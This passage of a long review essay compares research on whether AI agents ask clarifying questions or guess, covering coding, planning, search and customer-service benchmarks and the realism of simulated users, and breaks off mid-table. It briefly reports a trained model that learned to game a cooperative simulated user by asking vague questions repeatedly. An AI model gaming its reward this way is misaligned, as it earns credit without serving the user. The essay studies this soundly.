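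Neither figure predicts how often users will ignore an agent. People on Reddit are mostly strangers who can leave a discussion without consequence, whereas the manager wants the list by Friday and is the only person the agent is asking. The Reddit threads were also short, averaging fewer than four turns, counting the original post. Private messages between people who know each other are a closer comparison. Goddard and Gillespie cite a study of German WhatsApp chats in which people asked for repair much as they do face to face, although the study doesn't establish how often they got an answer.

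The comparison with Reddit is closer when an agent asks its question in a group, such as a team's chat channel, where everyone can assume that someone else will reply. But a group also has the advantage that other people can answer for the original writer, as they did in 102 of the repairs in the hand-coded sample. A colleague might well know the firm's rule about unsubscribed customers, though not whether the manager meant to remove duplicates or only fix spellings.

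Software can keep an unanswered question from getting lost. According to Anthropic, an application can notify someone by email or Slack when Claude is waiting for approval, and a session can shut down while a request is pending and resume from the same point once the answer arrives. The manager's agent could then ask about the unsubscribed customers on Thursday night without guessing or losing its work, but it would still need an answer early enough on Friday to finish the list before the mailing.

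## What coding agents lose when they cannot ask, and whether they ask when they can

Session logs show how often agents ask and how often users object, but not how a session would have gone without the exchange. Researchers test this by giving the same task to an agent that may ask questions and to one that may not. Most of these experiments use programming tasks because tests can check whether the result is right. Researchers need to measure how much worse agents do when they can't ask separately from whether they ask when they can, since an agent that would never have asked does no worse when it can't.

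### The same software problem, with and without questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which are real reports about Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. GPT-4o shortened every report, keeping the technical terms but dropping details such as error messages and code samples. In the condition where agents asked questions, GPT-4o also played the user. It had the full report, the developers' discussion of it and the names of the files to change, and it answered "I don't have that information" when asked about anything else. The researchers required the agents to ask questions, because most wouldn't have done so otherwise, and told the agents to stop after three exchanges.

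Under these conditions, Qwen 3 Coder solved 46% of the shortened problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.8%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% and Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%. Two older open models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, solved about 7% and 5%. Every model did significantly better than with the short report alone, by up to 74% in relative terms, but significantly worse than with the full report.

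When they asked questions, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of the score they got with the full report. Sonnet 4 reached 61%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. These percentages include problems the models could have solved without asking, so they overstate how much of the lost performance the answers recovered.

Sonnet 4 gained less from asking than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.5, partly because it explored the code so thoroughly on its own that it needed answers less. This exploration was expensive enough that the researchers ran Sonnet 4 on only 100 of the 500 problems in the condition without questions. The other reason is that Sonnet 4 improved on Sonnet 3.5 much more with the full report than with questions. The published shares imply that Sonnet 4 solved about 69% of the problems with the full report and Sonnet 3.5 about 50%, but with questions they were only two points apart.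 Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training doesn't prepare capable models to use what a user tells them. Three exchanges may also be too few to convey everything in a long report.

Some answers helped the weaker models more. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where it had asked which files to change, and 38% of the others. For Sonnet 4, the figures were 47% and 44%. The models chose when to ask, so this comparison is loose, but it fits the view that a capable agent can find out for itself, because it can locate files by searching the code. The code often doesn't show what the person expected the software to do, and nearly every exchange supplied some information of that kind. The experiment therefore supports that view for recorded facts, while the remaining gains support the view that conversation is the main channel, at least by the test of harm.

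Real users probably lose less than these figures suggest, because GPT-4o was told to make each summary too abstract for an agent to solve the problem from it. Real reports that human annotators had judged underspecified contained more error messages, code and steps to reproduce the fault than the summaries did. But some real reports are just as bare. One consists of a title and the sentence "Implementation of ASCII printing for Singularity Functions is needed."

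### Noticing that something is missing

The first test required the agents to ask questions, so it couldn't show whether they knew when to ask. In a second test, the same agents received either the full or the short report at random and could decide whether to ask. The researchers tried three instructions, ranging from a neutral one (ask if anything is unclear) to a strong one that said success depended on having all the relevant details. Without any such instruction, the models almost never asked.

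| Model | Short reports with no question: neutral | Short reports with no question: strong | Full reports with a needless question: neutral | Full reports with a needless question: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
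| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under the strong instruction, Sonnet 4 correctly decided whether to ask 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it had solved the most problems when the researchers forced it to ask. With the same instruction, Llama asked about nearly everything and DeepSeek-V2 about almost nothing, so encouraging agents to ask is not a reliable remedy on its own. The test counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, which may be unfair to an agent that reads for longer before asking.

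These results are the study's best support for the view that little is lost by removing conversation, because most of these agents would not have asked questions anyway. But the results measure what agents do by default, and the first experiment found that the same agents did better when they asked.

The models also differed in whether they read the code before asking. The Sonnet models read it first and then asked about what they couldn't learn from it. Qwen and DeepSeek asked straight away, and some of their questions had answers in the code, such as how a particular class worked. Qwen asked six questions per problem on average and Sonnet 4 asked four, but by a rough measure the two gained almost the same amount from the answers. An agent that opens the manager's customer list first can see where the firm records unsubscribes, so it can go straight to asking what should happen to the customers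 who have unsubscribed.

### An agent whose job is to notice

Agents miss these questions perhaps partly because they are busy writing code and don't stop to consider what they haven't been told. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent edit the code while another watched the record of the work for signs of missing information. On shortened SWE-bench Verified problems, again in OpenHands, the pair solved 69.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, while a single agent that was free to ask solved 61.2%.

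*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for Codex users, gives more figures from a revised version of the study. Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.4% with the full report. The single agent therefore recovered about two fifths of that 15.6-point loss, and the pair recovered nearly all of it.

The pair asked about 69% of the problems. It solved 76.9% of the rest, while the agent that couldn't ask had solved 77.6% of them, so the pair lost almost nothing by not asking there. This implies that the success rate on the problems it did ask about rose from about 44% to 66%. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 reached the same 69.4% overall, but it asked about 87% of the problems, with nearly nine questions each time compared with Sonnet 4.5's three.

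This is good evidence that agents' failure to ask can be changed, since the same model, with the same user available, gained 8 points from a different division of labour. It also weakens the view that little is lost when agents cannot ask, because that view assumes they will stay silent even when they can.

But Sonnet 4.5 without any questions already achieved 78% of its score with the full report. Some of that came from exploring the code, and some may have come from memory. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) avoided SWE-bench Verified in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* because frontier models have memorised many of its problems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also raise the possibility of leaked data. In one of their runs without questions, Qwen 3 Coder had to change how a program read two-digit years. It explored little of the code, but recalled the relevant web standards and correctly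 assumed what the missing text said. A model that remembers the fix doesn't need the missing text, so agents probably look better at finding missing information on this benchmark than they would be with a private customer list.

### When the files hold no answer

Bug reports suit an agent working alone because the existing program contains a lot of evidence about how it should behave. An agent loses much more from being unable to ask when there is no existing code to consult. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made three vague versions of each of 750 short programming exercises, by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing an exact term with a loose one. The exercises come with no project files, so an agent can only ask or guess. GPT-4o solved 89% of the exercises once it had the missing information and 9% without it.

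Loose terms did the most harm. One of the paper's examples is "clean up", the phrase the manager used. GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the exercises with a loose term, 9.8% with a missing goal and 10.4% with missing conditions. These percentages fit 11, 16 and 17 solved exercises out of 164, so the ranking depends on only a few exercises. *AM-Bench* found instead that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information.

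Current models lose just as much performance as the older GPT-4o when they build software from scratch without asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives the client's incomplete first request and some starting files. It can question a simulated client for any length of time, and then it has to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks with no access to the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start.

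A task in *SWE-Clar* counts as complete only if all of its roughly five requirements pass their tests. The requirements also include how other programs should call the software, which nobody could guess exactly. Luna met 38% of individual requirements without the client, 83% after asking and 93% when given everything in writing. An agent working alone therefore met a fair share of the requirements but almost never completed a task.

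*LHAW* uses 285 tasks from three benchmarks, one each for tool use, office work in a simulated company, and software repair. The researchers removed one or two pieces of information from each task and gave some agents a tool for asking a simulated user about the missing information. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

On the tool-using tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without questions and 78% with them. Asking added 13 points when one piece of information was missing and 42 when two were. The benefit also depended on what was missing. Without questions, Opus 4.5 still solved 92% of the tasks that lacked background knowledge, such as the meaning of a jargon term, and asking added nothing. It solved only 37 to 42% of those that lacked a goal, a constraint or a data source, and asking added 31 to 43 points.

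In the office tasks, the agents solved 54 to 69% of the 13 original tasks, which had complete instructions. They solved 29 to 34% of the incomplete versions without asking questions. Asking questions raised each model's score by 4 to 7 points, so it seems to have recovered only a small part of the loss.

| Task and model | Could not ask | Could ask | Had full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Edwards and Schuster, two agents) | 54.8% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
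| Tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 (*LHAW*) | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| New software, GPT-5.6 Luna (*SWE-Clar*) | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| New software, GLM-5.3 Flash (*SWE-Clar*) | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Short exercises, GPT-4o (*ClarEval*) | 8.9% | – | 89.0% |

The rows differ in their scoring and in how much the researchers removed, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The 100% for *LHAW* also partly reflects how the researchers selected tasks. They kept only tasks that several leading models could solve with full instructions, then chose half of the tool-using tasks because agents always failed without the missing piece. A random sample of office requests would contain more gaps that an agent can fill.

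Still, agents lose least where an existing program records much of what people want, and most where nothing does. This supports the view that a capable agent can find out what people want without asking, but only for requests about things that already exist in some detail. The results for new work favour the view that conversation is the main channel for clarifying intent. The manager's request involves both, because the list and the notes from earlier mailings already exist, but neither contains a decision that the manager has never made.

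The right-hand column shows that a complete written request did better than an incomplete one followed by questions in every row that tested questions. Writing can therefore replace the questions if somebody knows what to write. This favours the view that the conversation can move to an earlier stage.

### What agents do when the channel is open

In *LHAW*, how often agents asked varied widely by model. On the software repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The chance to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%. It didn't help Sonnet 4.5, which solved 79% either way, or Gemini 3 Flash.

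The view that agents lose little when they cannot ask questions is correct for Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks, because it never asked any when it could. Sonnet 4.5 fits the view that a capable agent can find out for itself, because it did better than GPT-5.2 when neither could ask. But GPT-5.2 did better than both when it could ask, so the tasks did contain gaps worth asking about, and the other two models missed them.

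The rates also depend on the set-up, so a single figure should not be read as a fixed trait of a model. On office tasks from the same simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs in *LHAW* but in 52% of the sessions that Gulati and colleagues recorded. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 32% of the *LHAW* runs and in none of the sessions that Gulati and colleagues recorded.

Describing the user differently can change how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was waiting to answer, and in another that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second. It asked less than half as many questions but lost about a third of the benefit of asking, so it evidently had some sense of which questions mattered most. The benefit was measured by how many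 steps of the tasks it got right.

Newer models still seem to ask mainly when they are stuck. Huang and colleagues counted how often agents asked questions in *AM-Bench*, which used models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, in 15.6% when context was missing and in 4.9% when constraints were missing. Missing constraints seldom prompt a question because they rarely stop an agent from finishing.

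Nobody answered those questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the results of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0 to 3.2% for missing constraints. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that one question brings out all the missing information. Even so, nearly all the rules would still be broken. The rule about unsubscribed customers is a missing constraint, and an agent that could have asked the manager about it probably wouldn't have.

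How often agents asked depended as much on the harness, the software around the model, as on the model itself. Agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of such runs in NullClaw and in 3% in another harness, OpenClaw. A firm that switches harnesses could therefore lose most of its agent's questions, even if it keeps the same model and the agent can still ask.

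Trinh and colleagues set a harder test of 300 tasks, half software repair and half database queries, each with three to five gaps that become visible only once the agent starts to work. On the repair tasks, four models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 67 to 85% of the time with full information, but 1 to 9% of the time when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

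The collapse is less severe than it looks, because the researchers chose tasks that agents could hardly ever solve without asking, and an agent had to close every gap to pass. On the repair tasks, the models asked about 24 to 36% of the gaps. If an agent has an independent 35% chance of finding each gap, it will find all the gaps in only 1.5% of tasks that have four. The rate per gap is more useful, and by that measure these models missed roughly two gaps in three, on tasks where their work had given them the chance to notice.

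Agents can do better when their instructions stress clarification. In *ClarEval*, where every agent had such instructions, GPT-5-Coder uncovered 95% of the missing technical conditions over a conversation and Claude Opus 4.1 uncovered 93%. The exercises are short, however, and a gap is easier to see in a ten-line exercise than in a large project. Letting the model decide whether to ask still seems risky. *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that methods which rely on the model's own judgement often miss necessary questions.

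### Looking first, then asking, then building

The experiments seem to give conflicting results about when an agent should ask. In *SWE-Clar*, agents did far better when they asked before coding than when they mixed the two. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the tasks when it had to finish asking first, but only 26% when it could keep questioning the client while it wrote the software. GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 39% to 13%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers as they revised their code. Laban and Hayashi saw a similar problem in chat, where models built on their own early guesses.

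*HiL-Bench* suggests the opposite. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task and the means to ask questions, but no access to the database. Its questions covered 11% of the information gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. It mostly couldn't tell what was missing without seeing the data.

The two results are compatible if reading and building are treated as separate stages. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the client's files while they asked questions, and had to wait only before writing code. The manager's agent could likewise open the list, find the duplicates and the unsubscribed customers, ask about both, and wait for the answers before deleting anything. The Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* worked in roughly this order, and the user did not need to stay until the end.

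This is the most direct experimental support for the view that the conversation can move to the start of the work. Real clients on Upwork also did much of their explaining early. In conversations where requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69% of them came out in the first quarter of the recorded exchange. But the timestamps don't show when the freelancers started to build, and the other 31% came later, when an agent working alone would have had nobody to tell it about them. The comparison of early and continued questions covers just two of the cheaper models, and stronger ones might cope better with answers that arrive partway through the work.

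All the users in these experiments were simulated. They replied at once, never lost patience and had the missing information in front of them. In *SWE-Clar*, another model checked each reply before the agent saw it and sent back 561 of 4,418 for revision. About half of those 561 were wrong at first, and most were right after revision. A real manager has no one checking their replies, may not answer until the next morning, and may never have thought about the question, so the gains from asking are likely to be smaller in an office than in any of these tests.

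## Whether questions reach the facts that matter, and whether people supply them

A question helps only if the agent asks about something that matters and the person's answer contains the missing fact. In the experiments on coding agents, the simulated users largely supplied the missing facts when asked. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested both the questions and the answers in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, scheduling machines and rostering nurses.

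In each task, the agent gets a short request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has a few facts about that day that are in neither. For example, a truck may have broken down that morning, or a carer's certificate may have lapsed although the records still list that carer for the job. The agent can ask questions, and the operator can send up to 15 messages. The agent is told that only its first plan counts, but it can revise the plan twice if the operator rejects it.

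### Which missing facts change the plan

The researchers used optimisation software to calculate how much an agent risks by not knowing each fact. They first gave every plan a loss. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. A workable plan that is 20% worse than the best one has a loss of 0.2, and no loss can exceed 1.

An agent that hasn't asked about a fact doesn't know whether the fact holds, but it still has to commit to one plan. Its safest choice is the plan with the smallest loss in the worse of the two cases. That loss is the fact's minimax regret:

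Δ(h) = minₓ max { ℓ(x; θ), ℓ(x; θ + h) }

Here θ is the planning problem as the agent knows it, θ + h is the same problem with the hidden fact h added, x is a plan, and ℓ is its loss. If the same plan is best with or without h, the regret is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking.

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to minimize the total distance. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. A plan that uses the extra time risks a loss of 1, because it is impossible if the earlier deadline holds. A plan that meets the 10:00 deadline works either way, but if that deadline did not exist, the vehicles would have driven 35.3% further than necessary, a regret of 0.353.

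The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. This sounds just as important, but the regret is zero because a shortest plan already has vehicle 2 back by then. The researchers call such a fact a twin, and use twins to distinguish an agent that works out what matters from one that asks about everything. Similarly, asking whether to sort the manager's customer list by surname sounds as reasonable as asking about unsubscribed customers, but the answer wouldn't affect who gets Friday's mailing.

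The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In the ride task, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline falls from 0.353 to 0.007 once the agent knows all the other hidden facts. Under the same condition, the regret for a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes rises from zero to 0.141. A fixed checklist of important questions would therefore miss some facts and waste effort on others.

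A fact can make a large difference to the calculated profit without being worth a question, if it doesn't change the best decision. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit is $2,800. An outdated price for glucose syrup would make it look like $3,250, but the best recipe would be the same. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so the agent should ask about it.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is, unlike the value of asking as M R and colleagues define it. A deadline that applies once a year gets the same score as one that applies every morning. Minimax regret is therefore a good test of whether an agent's questions concerned facts that could matter, but a poor rule for deciding when to interrupt someone.

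### What current models found out

The four models that Tang, Fan and colleagues tested produced an impossible first plan in 5 to 28% of tasks when they were given all the facts, and in 58 to 98% when they had to ask for hidden facts. The researchers used a simulated operator, which they had tuned to reply like the people in their study.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Last plan impossible | Relevant facts learned before first plan | Twins learned before first plan |
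|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

The failure rates are high partly by design. The researchers checked that the hidden facts changed which plan was best, so an agent that asked nothing was bound to fall short. In an ordinary office, many forgotten facts would not matter.

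The last two columns are more informative. An agent that asked questions without considering its plan would learn relevant facts and twins at about the same rate. The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of the twins, so their questions favored relevant facts only slightly. Even this difference is uncertain, because each model ran each task once. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals are 42 to 63% for relevant facts and 30 to 53% for twins.

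On the 17 tasks in the main set of larger problems, the preference for relevant facts over their twins disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on any of the smaller sets, but learned only 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. It planned well enough when it had every fact, with an average loss of 0.07, compared with 0.88 when it had to ask. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trouble with planning as well as asking, with a loss of 0.59 even when it had every fact.

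The agents could run optimisation software, which they could have used to choose better questions. Before asking about vehicle 1, they could have moved its deadline and checked whether the best plan changed. Tang, Fan and colleagues suggest ranking questions this way. This method would work less well for the manager's list, because no software can calculate the harm of emailing someone who has unsubscribed.

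User corrections made up for many of the questions the agents failed to ask. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, but its average loss fell from 0.98 on the first plan to 0.62 on the last. On the easy and medium tasks, the other three models ended with an average loss of at most 0.13 after rejections. This is further evidence that an unattended run loses a lot when the user can't correct the agent, even if the agent is poor at asking. But the operators in this study could see a check of each plan against the true conditions, and the manager has no such check.

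### What people left out of their answers

To find out how people answer, Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. Participants wrote 321 replies in their own words, averaging 24 characters, not counting spaces and punctuation. Replies from an ordinary simulated user, a language model with a single set of instructions and the same notes, averaged 35.

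People and the ordinary simulated user differed most after the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies to such plans, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulated user left that fact out 7% of the time.

Participants had the hidden facts on their screens, so ignorance doesn't explain the omissions. They also had the check of each plan and an optional helper that could point to the relevant note. The researchers wanted them to answer as readily as an expert who knows the day's facts by heart. The manager would have to remember the rule about unsubscribed customers without any of this help, and might write only "no, that's wrong".

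People also stop answering. M R and colleagues had 76 people describe a photograph so that an image generator could reproduce it, then answer as many of an assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The median was three answers per round, although participants expected a bonus for good results. They still left out details that mattered, even though they could look at the photograph throughout and their opening descriptions had a median length of 74 words.

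With an assistant trained to ask more useful questions, people gave 2.8 answers on average instead of 4.9, and the picture came out closer to the photograph. Each answer was longer, though, so people read and wrote somewhat more in total. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, when an agent starts with trivial questions, the manager may stop answering before it reaches the one about unsubscribed customers.

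Answering a question can also make people less careful about the topic it covers. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered questions checked the results less. Participants accepted 60% of faulty answers when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. In one example of the first kind, the assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install a smart lock personally. Its answer respected that choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the participant needed it installed within one week.

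They were also less likely to tell the assistant about such errors, naming them in 23% of cases compared with 37%. Across the experiment, people named only 72% of the errors they later said they had noticed. Some may have overstated what they noticed, since they reported it after the researchers had explained each error. Still, the result suggests that if the agent asks whether to merge duplicates and the manager says yes, the manager may not check whether a merged entry still shows that the customer unsubscribed.

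### Results that rest on simulated users

In Ask2Decide, testing with a simulated user made the agent look worse on its first plans than testing with people did, but slightly better after revisions. On the same 22 tasks, the agent's first plan was impossible in 48.5% of runs with the ordinary simulated user and 32.9% of sessions with people. After revisions, 6.1% of plans were impossible with the simulated user and 7.6% with people. The final gap is small, perhaps because the agent could ask again when a person rejected a plan without explaining why.

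The researchers then built a more realistic simulated operator from the recorded sessions. After a wrong plan, it left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies, close to the human rate. When it replaced the ordinary simulated user on 24 tasks, impossible first plans rose from 14 to 16, but optimal final plans also rose, from 17 to 20. When the agent received every fact at the start, at most two first plans were impossible with either simulated user. Missing information therefore hurt planning with both, although the exact scores differed.

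Larger studies of customer service also give reason for caution about simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users in the customer's role on the 165 tasks of tau-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models playing the customer made the agent look better than it did with people, but four models trained specifically to imitate users made it look worse.

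The simulated users tended to give more information at once and complain less than real people. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one supplies a full name, an email address and an order number. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. When a simulated user volunteers the order number, the test can't measure whether the agent would have asked for it.

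Tau-bench measures success imperfectly. Its automatic scoring checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, but people judged that 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% therefore shows how simulated users affect the benchmark's score, which may not match how well the agent served users.

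The error can also go in the other direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks according to how often GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated user. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. Some of the second gap is probably chance, because a model that fails a task five times in a row will often do better in the next test, but the first gap is harder to explain that way.

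No single correction would suit all users, either. In the same study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67% to 76%.

There is less evidence about coding, where most of the experiments on clarifying questions took place. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), people who use coding agents watched simulated versions of themselves continue their past sessions. Some found the simulated user wrote more formally, at greater length or more completely than they would have. Others felt it kept insisting on something they would have dropped.

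These problems affect only part of the earlier coding results. Comparing an agent that can't ask with one that has full information involves no user, so those scores don't depend on how realistic a simulated user is. The measured benefit of asking does, but the mixed results from Ask2Decide are a reason not to guess how much real users would change that benefit.

### "Anything else I should know?"

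In Ask2Decide, an agent can't uncover hidden facts by asking whether there is anything else to know, as a person taking over a job from a colleague might well do. The simulated operator answers only questions about a specific object, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", and asks the agent to narrow down any question that covers more than three objects. The researchers explain that without this rule, the agent could ask about "any other constraints" and receive every hidden fact at once.

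Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions and rewarded it when the answers made the user's goal easier to predict. Their first simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its goal in response to any vague question, and the model soon learned to ask vague questions repeatedly. For training, the researchers switched to a stricter simulated user that answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked".

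Other benchmarks have similar restrictions. The simulated user in *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on everyday errands such as rescheduling a family dinner, uses a short list of hidden details to answer direct questions and declines to answer anything else. Such restrictions also help keep the simulated user accurate. *MultiVerse* cites an audit that found errors in 40 to 47% of conversations with the original tau-bench user, and in 16% with a more tightly constrained one.

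Specific questions are good practice, since people favour them when repairing misunderstandings in conversation. But strictly requiring them probably makes agents look worse on large tasks. With 15 messages and three objects per question, an agent can ask about at most 45 objects, and it has to guess which flights or work orders something has happened to. A real dispatcher who was asked "Has anything changed since these records were made?" could answer that a truck has broken down.

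It is unclear how much people would volunteer in reply to such a question, because the human participants in Ask2Decide were told to follow the same rule. The simulated operator, whose habits came from those participants, did volunteer some facts. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52% of the relevant facts before its first plan but had asked about only 39%, so a quarter of what it learned came up while it was asking about something else. An agent that doesn't converse misses these facts as well as the ones it would have asked about.

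An open question seems most useful when the person knows a fact is relevant but hasn't mentioned it. The dispatcher knows that the broken truck matters, but the manager may have forgotten that the list contains unsubscribed customers. If so, the manager will sincerely answer "no" to "Anything else I should know?", whereas a question about unsubscribed customers would remind the manager of the rule.

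### Searching and then asking

Agents that search the web face a similar choice between searching further and asking the user. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese. Each question takes several searches to answer and contains one to three ambiguities or factual errors, 463 in total. One question describes a northern city listed among the top three for beer festivals, which could be Munich if the list covers the world or Harbin if it covers China. A simulated user can supply the clue that resolves each ambiguity or error.

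An early wrong guess can go unnoticed and spoil every later step. In another question, the agent has to identify a game that won an award, find the publisher of the game it followed, and then look up another of that publisher's games. Two games by the same studio had won awards. If the agent picks the wrong one, it still finds a real publisher, but the rest of its search concerns the wrong company.

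The researchers ran the models once with neutral instructions and once with a hint that the question might be ambiguous and that they should ask if necessary. With the hint, the average F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9% across the ten models with usable results for both runs. F1 rewards a model for asking about real ambiguities and penalises unnecessary questions. The average share of correct final answers rose much less, from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often with the hint, but its final accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

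Part of the difference arises because the questions contain about two ambiguities each, and an agent that resolves only one usually still gets the wrong answer. The agent also has to do the ordinary searching correctly. But ambiguity was clearly a large part of the difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81% of the questions correctly in their original, unambiguous form and 40.8% in the ambiguous form with neutral instructions.

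Noticing an ambiguity and asking a good question about it were separate skills. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task under neutral instructions, but about 95% of those questions addressed the ambiguity. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but only 61% of its questions both addressed the ambiguity and helped it get past the ambiguous step.

Tao and colleagues then compared what nine of the models did at 146 ambiguous steps that all nine had reached. When a model searched and then asked the user, it got past the step 93.4% of the time. When it guessed instead, it succeeded 56.5% of the time after three or fewer searches and 51.9% after more than three. Models almost never asked before searching, so these figures can't show whether searching first is better than asking straight away.

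Every model did much better when it asked than when it guessed, but this gap probably overstates how much a question would help in practice. The models chose when to ask, and may have asked mainly where the ambiguity was easiest to see. The simulated user also always had a clue that resolved the ambiguity, whereas participants in Ask2Decide often kept such clues to themselves, and the manager may not have one.

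The comparison between short and long searches is weaker evidence. Tao and colleagues suggest that models that keep searching have often found several candidates but fail to ask which one the user means. That is plausible, but harder steps also lead to more searching, and the gap is less than five points. For MiniMax-M2.7, longer searches did slightly better. It seems safe to say only that extra searching was a poor substitute for asking when what the user meant couldn't be found on the web.

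Models generally detected factual errors in a question more easily than descriptions that fit more than one thing. A search based on a false description finds nothing or contradicts it, which gives the agent a reason to stop. If a description fits two cities, the agent finds a matching city on the first try and has no such reason. The manager's "clean up" is ambiguous in the same way.

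## Rules and training for deciding when a question is worth asking

An agent that may send the manager only one or two questions a night needs a way to choose them. Under a rule from decision theory, the agent should ask only if it expects the answer to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking. Gulati and colleagues trace this rule to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

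### The value of asking

Let θ be what the user wants, a an action the agent could take, and U(θ, a) how good the result would be. The value of asking question q, with y as the user's answer, is

V(q) = E_y [ maxₐ E(U(θ, a) | y) ] − maxₐ E(U(θ, a))

The first term is the average result of taking the best action after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second is the expected result of the best action the agent could take now. If c is the burden the question places on the user, the agent should ask when V(q) > c.

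In a constructed example, the manager also wants the agent to send Friday's mailing to "the customers". There is an 80% chance that this means the retail customers and a 20% chance that it means the trade customers. Sending it to the right group is worth 10, and sending it to the wrong group is worth −20 because the mailing can't be recalled. Asking a question deducts 1. If the agent sends the mailing to the retail customers without asking, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Knowing the answer raises the result to 10, a gain of 6, so the question is worth asking even after the deduction of 1.

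Now suppose the agent only prepares a draft. If it picks the wrong group, the manager notices and has the draft redone, and the result is worth 8. Acting at once then yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, so asking is worth only 0.4.

| Situation | Expected result without asking | Expected result after asking, before the cost | Value of asking | Ask at a cost of 1? |
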